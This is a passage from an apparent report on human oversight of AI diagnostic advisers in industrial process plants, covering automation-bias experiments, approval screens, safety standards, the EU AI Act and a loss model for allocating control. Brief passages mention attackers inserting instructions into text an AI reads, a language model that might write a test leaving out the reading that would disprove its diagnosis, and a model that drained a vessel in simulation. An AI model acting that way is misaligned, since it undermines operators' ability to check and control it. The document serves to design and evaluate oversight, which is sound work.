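A good system rarely gives a wrong diagnosis, so a plant could wait years for enough of them to calculate how often operators catch them. It can instead insert wrong diagnoses into simulator sessions, and it can also measure operators' checking directly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a verification score, the share of the relevant readings that a person opens before ordering a repair. In their experiment, students who later caught a wrong diagnosis had averaged 0.89 on the first nine faults, compared with 0.49 for those who accepted it. A low score can warn of trouble before an error occurs. People can open a reading without taking it in, however, so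 a high score is weaker evidence that they would catch a wrong diagnosis.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to failures of a diagnostic aid during practice in the capsule simulation. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not perfectly. In earlier work by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses but did not make them watch the plant more closely when no alarm was on.

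Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid does not report a fault. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, who had all practised on ten faults and heard that the aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

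| | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice with faults that the alarm missed greatly reduced omission errors (overlooking a fault when no alarm sounds) but did not reduce commission errors (accepting a wrong diagnosis). Participants learned to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis. By the 14th fault, all of them had seen the alarm fail at least twice, including on the 13th, and most still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

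The students who had only received a warning caught up after the first missed fault in the test. They seem to have learned as much from one real failure as they would have from the training. The advantage of training is that the first failure happens in a simulator, where it does no damage. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference of 80% against 18% is unlikely to be due to chance.

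To make fewer commission errors, trainees have to see wrong diagnoses. In the later capsule experiment with 88 students, seeing one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session was associated with a drop in acceptance of wrong diagnoses from 20% to under 5%. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report of that experiment, found no significant difference in how long the two groups took to approve or reject a diagnosis. The intervention therefore added one fault to a session that followed about four hours of practice and a test.

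In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The capsule results are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure still accepted the second wrong diagnosis. The results also support their doubts about instructions, because every student had been warned.

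A training programme for the hot reactor should therefore include several staged software failures. In one session the software might report sensor drift when the cooling valve is stuck, and in another it might report nothing. The instructor has to reveal each failure afterwards. Trainees also need to see plenty of correct diagnoses, and the instructor should track how often they accept them, in case the staged failures make them reject good advice.

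How often to repeat the training is a harder question. The students in these experiments faced the critical failure within hours of the first failure, but an operator may face it three years later, after hundreds of correct diagnoses.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. It can mean that people see into the automation and follow how it works, or that they see through it and forget it is there. An ordinary control loop is transparent in the second sense. It holds the reactor at the right temperature while the operator forgets about the valve. This is convenient until the valve reaches the end of its travel and the loop can no longer correct the temperature.

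Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The airliner had an automatic function that could push the nose down, and its developers designed it to work unnoticed. The function acted on false sensor readings in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots had to deal with its effects but had few ways to see it working.

The best evidence on automation transparency in process plants comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed what the automation attached to individual components was doing, including controllers, protective functions and interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions hold). Crews performed better with these displays. In the third,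 automation took over executing procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not reappear.

This may be because the operator has to check different things in each case. An operator can check "Valve closed because the tank level is low" against a single reading, but seeing that an agent is on step 14 of a procedure doesn't tell the operator whether it chose the right procedure. However, the third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and the display style, so it can't show which of them mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that the principle extends to agents.

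AI diagnostic software resembles the agent more than the interlock, but a plant can still apply the better-supported finding to the equipment beneath the software. For the hot reactor, the display would show the controller's cooling demand, the measured valve position and the water flow side by side. At Three Mile Island, a light showing the valve's actual position, instead of the command it had received, would have provided this simple kind of transparency.

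Evidence about agents in other fields is mixed. The most prominent design model comes from US military research and sets out what an agent should disclose to the person supervising it. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on the model and found that task performance improved as predicted in some but not in others. Gains in situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also interpreted the model differently across experiments, so the experiments did not all test the same thing.

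According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate and somewhat faster, but also more dependent on the automation. The meta-analysis covered many forms of transparency, from raw data to confidence ratings, so a plant can't use the average result to choose a display.

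Working operators seem to value understanding a system. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced British rail signallers at four control centres for 90 minutes each and asked about their trust in the software that sets routes for trains. The software does not show which route it will set next, so the signallers rely on experience to decide when to step in. Understanding was the strongest factor in their trust, whereas laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most. This may be because the software had run for decades and the signallers could take its reliability for granted. The study compared trust with what signallers did, but did not test whether those who understood the software caught more of its mistakes.

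### Reasons and confidence figures

An explanation can give the operator something to check, but it can also just make a diagnosis seem better supported. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) on judging reviews and answering reasoning questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found the same for written answers to factual questions, although people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources.

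Suppose the software reports that the reactor's temperature sensor is drifting "because the reading has risen steadily while the feed has not changed". A sticking valve would produce the same pattern, so this reason doesn't help the operator distinguish between the two causes. A more useful reason would give a reading that differs between them, such as "because the second thermometer reads cooler than normal". The operator can then check that thermometer and reject the diagnosis if it reads hot.

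Pharmer and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on a simpler task. Psychology students steered an on-screen ship to avoid another ship, while an aid recommended which way to turn. The rules they had learned favoured turning right and passing behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better.

In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took these rules into account, along with safety and efficiency. The researchers compared the results with an earlier study in which the aid had ignored the rules. The students accepted 72% of correct turn recommendations, compared with 66% in the earlier study, and 68% of wrong ones, compared with 85%. Both changes are improvements, but the students still accepted wrong advice only four percentage points less often than correct advice.

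The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the researchers changed the aid as well as the instructions. They attribute the improvement to left turns, where the students had most reason to doubt the advice. But they give the earlier acceptance rate for left turns as 48% in one place and 63% in another. The new rate was 61%, so there was no improvement if the earlier rate was 63%.

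The second experiment compared students who saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation with students who did not, 28 in each group. The aid was right on 24 of the 32 turns. The acceptance rates in the table below combine both groups.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Share actually right | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

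Students who saw the figure accepted 76% of the correct recommendations, compared with 75% for those who didn't. They also accepted 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 51%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the larger one was in accepting wrong recommendations. Both groups responded correctly on about 68% of the turns, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

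The display may have failed because its confidence figures were too similar. They varied by about 15 points while the aid's true accuracy varied by about 41, so a student would have had to notice that 78% meant "always right" and 66% meant "often wrong". The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a better-scaled figure. Before showing confidence figures to operators, a plant should check them against past cases. About nine in ten of the diagnoses marked 90% should have been correct. The plant should check dangerous faults separately, because a good average can hide inaccurate confidence figures for them.

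Trust again predicted behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, differences in the students' trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed the advice, so a supplier's finding that operators "trust the explanations" cannot replace the two rates.

### Who diagnoses first?

Designers can help operators check advice by changing when they see it. The simplest way is to have operators record their own diagnosis first. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked in this order and rarely gave up a correct judgement, but their expertise and the familiar material may explain this.

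*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on choosing healthier meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They also liked the designs less, and a plant should expect the same of its operators because the designs take more effort to use.

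When operators record their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, agreement between the two is also better evidence that the diagnosis is right. In the earlier example, the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, the operator is right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. If they choose the same wrong cause in 3 of those 6, they agree in 59 cases and are right in 56 of them, or 95%. The other 41 cases are worth checking in the field. If the operator sees the software's answer first, agreement may mean only that the operator copied it.

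In a second design, the software first lists several possible causes, rather than giving a single answer, with the evidence for and against each, and the operator chooses. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this design on judging house prices. People made more accurate decisions than when they received a recommendation and relied less on the AI, though they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. For the hot reactor, the list would show "second thermometer also hot" as evidence against sensor drift, so the operator would not have to search for the contradiction.

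In the third design, the operator makes the diagnosis and the software checks it for conflicts with the evidence. If the operator enters "sensor drift", for example, the software displays a warning that a second thermometer agrees with the sensor. If it finds no conflict, it displays nothing. *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) tested this design with hospital laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood. The staff made fewer errors with the software than without it.

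Critiquing can help operators keep their diagnostic skills, because they still diagnose faults themselves. But if the software stays silent when it finds no conflict, an operator may take the silence as confirmation, even when the software has made the same mistake or has no data from the instrument that matters. A message such as "no conflict found, valve position not measured" would be safer.

A process fault can get worse while an operator thinks, which isn't a concern when judging meals, house prices or blood samples. All three designs require the operator to do more work before acting, so they suit a slow fault better than one that trips the plant in seven minutes. During an alarm flood, an operator asked to enter a diagnosis for every alarm would probably choose the first item on the list.

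### Approval or veto

An operator who only has to press a button can start a repair fastest by pressing it at once. Manzey and colleagues suggest another reason why the capsule students with the approval version tended to skip the control adjustments needed to verify the hardest faults. The aid made all the control adjustments during a repair, and these students seem to have carried the habit of not making adjustments over into their checking.

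The approval version also gave the students less practice at carrying out actions themselves. The students handled faults without the aid both before and after working with it. Over the one session, those who had used the approval version did not get better at stabilising the system by hand, while the other groups did. Their ability to diagnose faults improved as much as that of the students who had worked without an aid.

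In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people who could veto the aid's actions spent more time checking diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. They also did better when the aid broke down completely and they had to work by hand.

These results don't show that a veto makes people more careful than approval, because Lorenz and colleagues compared the veto with recommendations that the operator had to carry out, not with approval. Checking a recommendation delayed the repair, whereas checking within the veto's fixed interval did not. Strong practice effects also make the comparison harder to interpret.

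If the guaranteed pause caused the improvement, a plant could add one to approval. The approval button might stay inactive for 20 seconds while the screen shows the evidence. The software still wouldn't act if the operator was away from the desk, so the plant would keep approval's main protection. A fair test would use separate groups to compare approval with a pause, approval without one and a veto with the same pause. The pause would take 20 seconds for every fault, even when the software's diagnosis was correct, and some operators would spend it looking at another screen.

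### An approval screen for the hot reactor

Suppose a reactor's cooling valve is stuck, but the software has diagnosed a drifting temperature sensor and recommends switching the control loop to manual and keeping the reactor running. The reactor normally runs at 63 °C. The main sensor reads 74 °C and the second thermometer 73 °C. The controller's output to the cooling valve is 95%, but the water flow has barely changed. At this rate, the plant will trip in 25 minutes.

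The screen would first show these readings without a diagnosis, and the operator would choose a cause from a list that includes "other" and "can't tell". Only then would the software's diagnosis appear, next to the readings that ought to accompany it:

| | Expected with a drifting sensor | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Second thermometer | Below 63 °C | 73 °C |
| Cooling-water flow | High, matches the demand | Low, does not match |

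Engineers should fill in the "expected" column for each fault in advance. If the language model that made the diagnosis also wrote the test for it, the model might leave out the reading that would prove the diagnosis wrong.

The next table gives the basis for each element. The times are rough guesses, which the plant would have to measure.

| Element | Basis | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Valve demand, position and flow together | Component displays helped licensed nuclear crews | None |
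| Operator's diagnosis first | Reduced reliance on wrong advice about meals; untested here | 10–30 seconds |
| Expected and actual readings side by side | Evidence for and against helped people judge house prices; untested here | 5–10 seconds |
| Operator types in the second thermometer's reading before approving | Capsule students misreported readings they had opened; the remedy is untested | 5 seconds |
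| A button that moves the valve slightly to test it | Capsule students skipped laborious checks; the remedy is untested | Up to a minute |
| "Reject" takes as little work as "approve" | People labelling data corrected fewer errors when correction took more work | None |
| No confidence figure until the plant has checked it against past cases | Poorly scaled figures did not help students steer ships | None |
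| Time left before a trip | Untested | None |

The operator has time for all of this with 25 minutes left. If only seven remain, the screen should drop the first diagnosis and the valve test but keep the comparison of readings, which reveals the most for the time it takes. The screen should always have a separate button for cutting the feed, because doing so is safe under most of the likely causes and the operator shouldn't have to finish a form first.

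Operators can also click through a screen without checking the advice, even when each element on it is sensible. The plant should therefore test the complete screen against its current one in the simulator, giving the same operators correct diagnoses, wrong diagnoses and faults that the software misses. The new screen is worth the extra seconds if operators reject more of the wrong diagnoses, still accept as many correct ones and take no longer to reach a safe state. If they start typing 63 °C from habit without reading the second thermometer, the plant should remove the box for that reading.

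## What do safety standards and law require of the person?

Safety standards and the EU's AI Act do not generally require a person to approve what a diagnostic system does. In a safety assessment, engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail about one time in ten. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, but many plant systems are not high-risk, and the oversight rules will not apply to the rest until December 2027 at the earliest.

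The AI Act is binding law. Regulators use IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, to judge whether a plant has met its legal duties, though the standard is not itself law. In Britain, HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells assessors of major-hazard sites to compare a plant's measures with IEC 61511 or an equivalent, which may be the company's own standard. Security agencies have published voluntary advice on AI in control systems.

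### Why the safety system does not wait for approval

A safety instrumented system trips the reactor at a fixed limit without asking anyone, because asking would make it less reliable. Suppose its sensor, logic and valve together fail on one demand in 100. If the trip also needed an operator's approval, and the operator failed to give it in time on one demand in ten, then:

chance that the trip fails = 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%

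The trip would fail about 11 times as often. IEC 61511 still allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system, for instance by responding to an alarm, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. The plant then has to show that the whole chain, including the person, is reliable enough.

Automatic trips can cause needless shutdowns because they also act on false readings from their own sensors. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, points out that people can recognise a false alarm and prevent the shutdown. This is a good reason to let the operator respond before the process reaches the trip limit, but not to delay the trip itself.

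Engineers keep the safety system separate from ordinary control so that one failure is less likely to disable both. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, lists failures that separation reduces, including those with a common cause, such as a lost power supply, and systematic ones, such as the same programming mistake in both systems. Its guidance is for buyers of products that combine control and safety, which can weaken the separation.

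An AI adviser belongs with the control system. It can read the safety system's data but should have no way to change or bypass a trip. If it can change set points, the plant also has to treat it as a possible cause of faults. Under HSE technical guidance, a plant may not claim a failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, for a system that is not safety-related. In Alhazmi's tests, a language model drained a vessel in a simulated plant that needed no intervention. If engineers had assumed one failure in 11 years and an AI system caused an upset like that every year, the plant would need trips about 11 times as reliable to stay as safe as they had assumed.

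### How much protection can an operator provide?

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of a fault by the probability that each layer of protection fails, and compare the result with a target, as the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of HSE, explains. Suppose the hot reactor loses cooling once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and the trip fails on one demand in 100:

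0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would be one in 1,000.

HSE gives the standard figure of one failure in ten as typical for operator action, and one in 100 as the best a plant can claim. The tool in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* checks whether the one-in-ten figure is justified for an alarm, but does not cover claims of one in 100.

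HSE's guidance on operator response classes an alarm as a "low integrity" function if the plant claims that it reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system, and inspectors will look for compliance with IEC 61511. Even a low integrity alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary alarm.

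Multiplying the probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. If one temperature sensor supplies both the controller and the alarm, a false reading can cause the fault and keep the alarm silent. The operator then provides no protection against that fault, however skilled they are.

An article in the magazine of an automation engineers' society (ISA, 2016) discusses a plant that claimed a tenfold risk reduction for its control system and another tenfold reduction for an alarm that ran in the same system but used separate sensors. It suggests that a hundredfold reduction may be the most a plant should claim for the two together, partly because the protection includes a person. Adding an AI adviser would be a weak reason to claim a further tenfold reduction, since the adviser would depend on the same operator and probably the same sensors.

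An adviser could reduce the protection. HSE expects any software that supports the operator's response to be as reliable as the claim requires. Suppose the operator relies on the adviser to choose a response, the adviser is wrong 20% of the time, and the operator accepts 43% of its wrong diagnoses, as students did in the first capsule experiment. If every accepted wrong diagnosis led to the wrong response, the response would fail 8.6% of the time from bad advice alone. That would use up most of the 10% allowance, which also has to cover missed alarms, slow responses and broken sensors.

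A plant can avoid this problem by choosing a response that needs no diagnosis. According to InstrumentationTools' *Alarm system management procedures*, EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, recommends that each safety-related alarm have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. For the hot reactor, the response could be to cut the feed. The adviser could then help find the cause.

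### How much time must the operator have?

The international alarm standard, IEC 62682, requires every alarm to have a defined response that the operator can complete in time. The time available depends on the process, so the plant has to compare it with the time the operator needs for each alarm.

If a reading keeps moving past its alarm and trip limits, the process eventually reaches an unsafe state, according to the refining trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025). If the safety assessment counts the operator and the trip as separate layers of protection, the operator's response to the alarm has to take effect before the trip.

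For the hot reactor, the times might look like this, in minutes:

| | Free the cooling valve | Cut the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and read the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Decide what to do | 5 | 1 |
| Carry it out | 12 | 1 |
| Wait for the temperature to stop rising | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 6 |

If the plant will trip 25 minutes after the alarm, the operator has time for either response. If it will trip after seven minutes, only the feed cut is fast enough, with one minute to spare. If the operator then waited two minutes for an adviser to check its proposal, the feed cut would be too late.

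An adviser might also shorten the decision from five minutes to two, but the plant should still base its assessment on the time an operator needs without it, in case it is out of service when the alarm goes off. The plant should measure that time in a simulator with other alarms sounding, because an operator may be dealing with several at once.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. A supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

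- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is working badly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The supplier can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the plant to carry out, or both.

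Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It requires human confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A veto arrangement, or even autonomous operation, could therefore comply if the operator can follow what the system is doing and stop it.

When an operator stops an AI system that has been adjusting the cooling of a chemical reactor, the reactor still produces heat, so another controller or the operator has to take over at once. To make the stop safe, the supplier and the plant need to decide in advance which settings the process should return to.

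The power to override can also reduce safety. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started correctly, but the operators cut their flow. If an AI system is meant to shut down a dangerous process, an easy override would let an operator repeat that mistake. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow a supplier to restrict the override in such a case, but no court has yet ruled on this.

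The duty on automation bias is also limited, because the Act uses the term to mean overtrust in AI outputs (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The article does not mention the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, although an operator who wrongly dismisses a leak alarm can cause just as much damage.

### Which plant systems are high-risk?

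A system can be high-risk in two main ways. It can be a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, or a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment before sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the infrastructure category as covering only AI that directly protects people or equipment from physical harm, and only in organisations that a member state has formally designated as critical.

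| System | In the infrastructure category, under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Any AI in an oil refinery, oil pipeline or hydrogen plant | No |
| AI safety component in the nuclear part of a power station | No |
| AI that stops equipment in a designated power station when it detects danger | Yes |
| AI that forecasts electricity demand | No |
| AI that warns grid operators of a likely outage | No |
| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |

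A chemical plant that supplies none of the listed services is also outside the category. The refineries, oil pipeline and nuclear plant where the accidents described earlier happened are outside it too. AI at such sites could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, and the plants must also follow other safety laws.

The last two rows of the table show how uncertain a diagnostic adviser's position is. Both systems detect problems and leave the decision to a person. The draft excludes the outage warning partly because the warning only gives the operator more options, yet the draft also says that human involvement cannot by itself change a system's classification. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by adding an approval button. It can't avoid them by splitting the work between several AI agents either, because the draft treats agents that work together for a high-risk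 purpose as one system.

Separate protective equipment can also affect the classification, because one consideration in the draft is whether a backup could prevent the harm if the AI failed. The draft excludes a gas pipeline maintenance tool partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. A power station with a sound safety instrumented system would therefore have a better case that its adviser is not a safety component.

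The law changed after the Commission published the draft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation, automation or convenience, when these are unrelated to safety. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A program sold as a production optimiser could therefore be included if its mistakes could overheat a reactor.

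The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The 2026 regulation also postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply to high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements for machinery into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A plant that installs an adviser in early 2027 might therefore never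 have to comply, although its operators would face the same risk of automation bias.

Suppliers and users of AI advisers in EU plants must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the adviser is high-risk. These measures must take into account the staff's training and the setting. Suppliers and users do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so a short course could satisfy the law without including practice on wrong diagnoses. In the capsule experiments, such practice worked much better than a warning.

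### Advice from security agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) places more demands on people than Article 14 does. It advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It also concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

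Alhazmi's later results weaken the argument that language models are too unreliable to control a process, but they don't show that a model could replace a trip.

The agencies also give a security reason for human approval, which applies however accurate the model is. An attacker might tamper with an AI system's data or insert instructions into the text it reads. The agencies therefore recommend sending data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. An AI that only advises can work this way because the operator makes the change by hand, but an autonomous system needs a connection back to the valves, which an attacker could also use.

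To address the loss of skill, CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and maintaining staff's ability to run the plant without AI. A plant should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

Technical standards are less helpful. The agencies found that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial plants. A supplier's certificate for good AI management is therefore weak evidence that its AI adviser is reliable enough to support a safety alarm.

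### Does a duty of oversight shift the blame?

Critics argue that oversight duties make a person responsible for errors that the person can't detect. The supplier provides a stop button and a warning about automation bias, the plant assigns an operator, and everyone can then describe the system as supervised. When the operator accepts wrong advice from the system, the operator appears to be at fault.

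The capsule experiments support the critics on detection, because many students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

The evidence on blame is more mixed. Official investigators of the Three Mile Island, Texas City and Marshall accidents did not blame the operators alone, but their job was to find causes. Employers and courts decide whom to punish, and they may be less forgiving.

Supporters of the oversight duty can reply that Article 14 regulates the system's design and does not make the operator guarantee its output. If a trained operator can't detect the system's errors with the readings and time available, it is hard to argue that people can oversee it "effectively". On this reading, an undetectable error would be evidence against the supplier. Without the duty, the operator might also have no way to stop the system.

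The reply is sound in principle, but the Act gives no figure for effective oversight. A supplier could point to its manual, warning and stop button without measuring how many wrong diagnoses operators catch. Functional safety handles this better because a plant has to estimate how often the operator will fail and provide other protection for when the operator doesn't respond. The same could apply to an AI adviser. If simulator tests showed that operators caught only half of its wrong diagnoses, the plant would have to plan for the other half and could not easily blame an operator who missed one.

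Good records would also make it harder to blame the wrong person. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of human users. Otherwise the log may show that the operator put the cooling loop on manual but not that the software had diagnosed a faulty sensor and recommended the switch.

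## How can control be allocated fault by fault?

A plant can compare the expected loss if the software acts at once with the expected loss if it waits for an operator. Waiting is better when wrong actions cause large losses, the software is often wrong and the operator catches a good share of its errors. The better choice can differ between two faults in the same reactor, and it can change during a single fault as the time left to act shrinks.

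### A simple loss model

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed this kind of comparison for detecting failures. Their test weighs how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are and what each outcome costs. We can adapt it to a diagnosis that comes with an action, using six numbers:

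- *p* is the share of the software's diagnoses that are right.
- *d* is the share of wrong diagnoses that the operator catches.
- *r* is the share of right diagnoses that the operator rejects.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong action.
- *R* is the loss from rejecting a right diagnosis.
- *D* is the cost of the delay and interruption each time the software asks for approval.

If a caught error costs nothing more, the average losses per diagnosis are:

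loss under autonomy = (1 − p) × L

loss under approval = (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L + p × r × R + D

Approval is therefore better when:

(1 − p) × d × L > p × r × R + D

The left side is the loss the operator prevents by catching errors, and the right side is the loss the operator adds by rejecting good advice and taking time.

Suppose one unit is $1,000, with *L* = 100, *R* = 10, *D* = 2 and *r* = 0.05. These four values are invented. We can set *d* to 0.57, the share of aided students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. The lower accuracy in the table, 83%, is roughly what the specialist model scored in Kim's test.

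| Accuracy | Loss under autonomy | Loss under approval | Saved by catching errors | Cost of rejections and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 17.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.57 | 2.5 |

When the loss from a wrong action, *L*, is 100 units, approval is clearly worth having at 83% accuracy and breaks even with autonomy at about 96%. At 99%, approval adds more than four times the loss it prevents, and autonomy is better unless *L* exceeds about 438 units.

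*L* depends on the action as well as the fault. A needless feed cut does far less harm than wrongly taking a hot reactor's cooling loop off automatic. The first action could run without approval while the second waits for it, even if the diagnoses behind them are equally accurate. So a plant should choose an arrangement for each pair of diagnosis and action. For a diagnosis of "sensor drift", *p* should be the share of such reports that turn out to be right, because nobody knows the true fault when the report arrives.

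After an error is caught, the real cause usually still has to be found. If finding it costs 40 units, each caught error saves 60 instead of 100, and the saving at 83% accuracy falls from 9.7 to 5.8, so approval is still the better option in this case.

Estimating the loss under a veto arrangement also requires the share of proposals that the operator looks at before the delay runs out. If that share is a half and the delay again adds 2 units of loss, the loss at 83% accuracy is about 14.4, between the losses for approval and autonomy. But this comparison understates the loss from approval, because an operator who misses half the proposals under a veto would miss them under approval too, and then nothing would happen until somebody noticed.

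### Where the model misleads

The model treats *d* as fixed, but operators probably catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, had people watch a simulated aircraft display for failures while they flew by hand. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, an earlier flight simulation study with 40 people, found that participants were much worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. If *d* fell to 0.2 at 99% accuracy, a wrong action would have to cost about 1,250 units before requiring approval was worthwhile.

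Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which finds that keeping people checking consistently requires sharply higher pay as AI errors become rarer. The formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* predicts that a better algorithm can lead to worse combined results because people put in less effort.

People watch automation more closely after it fails, though perhaps not for long. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, put 20 students in a driving simulator with automatic speed control. When the car ahead braked hard, the students had to brake themselves. They took 1.62 seconds on average with no alert and 1.29 seconds once they were used to one. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds. For half of them, the alert failed again straight afterwards,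 and they took 1.73 seconds. But the students' trust soon recovered, and the researchers advise against assuming that drivers stay vigilant. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on people supervising AI agents, also found that the extra checking after a visible failure seemed short-lived. The evidence conflicts, because the capsule students kept up their extra checking for a whole session. Even so, a plant shouldn't use a value of *d* measured the day after training.

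It also should not use a value measured when workload is low. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found that 96 participants noticed fewer automation failures when their workload was high. The participants also overlooked the automation's misses, which the loss model leaves out, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

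Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on rare faults. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), which presents a diagnostic system for industrial machines, notes that labelled examples of faults are often scarce, especially under new operating conditions. Suppose that 980 of every 1,000 diagnoses concern common faults and are 99.8% accurate, while the other 20 concern rare faults and are 60% accurate. Overall accuracy is 99%, which would favour autonomy, but for the rare faults alone, approval would save 22.8 units per diagnosis and cost 2.3. In practice, there would be too few rare cases to measure the 60% accuracy.

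*D* isn't constant either. Much of it is the chance that approval comes too late, multiplied by the resulting loss. If that loss is 200 units, a 1% chance accounts for all 2 units in the example. At 83% accuracy, requiring approval is no longer worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 5%. The same proposal could therefore need approval 25 minutes before a trip but run automatically five minutes before it.

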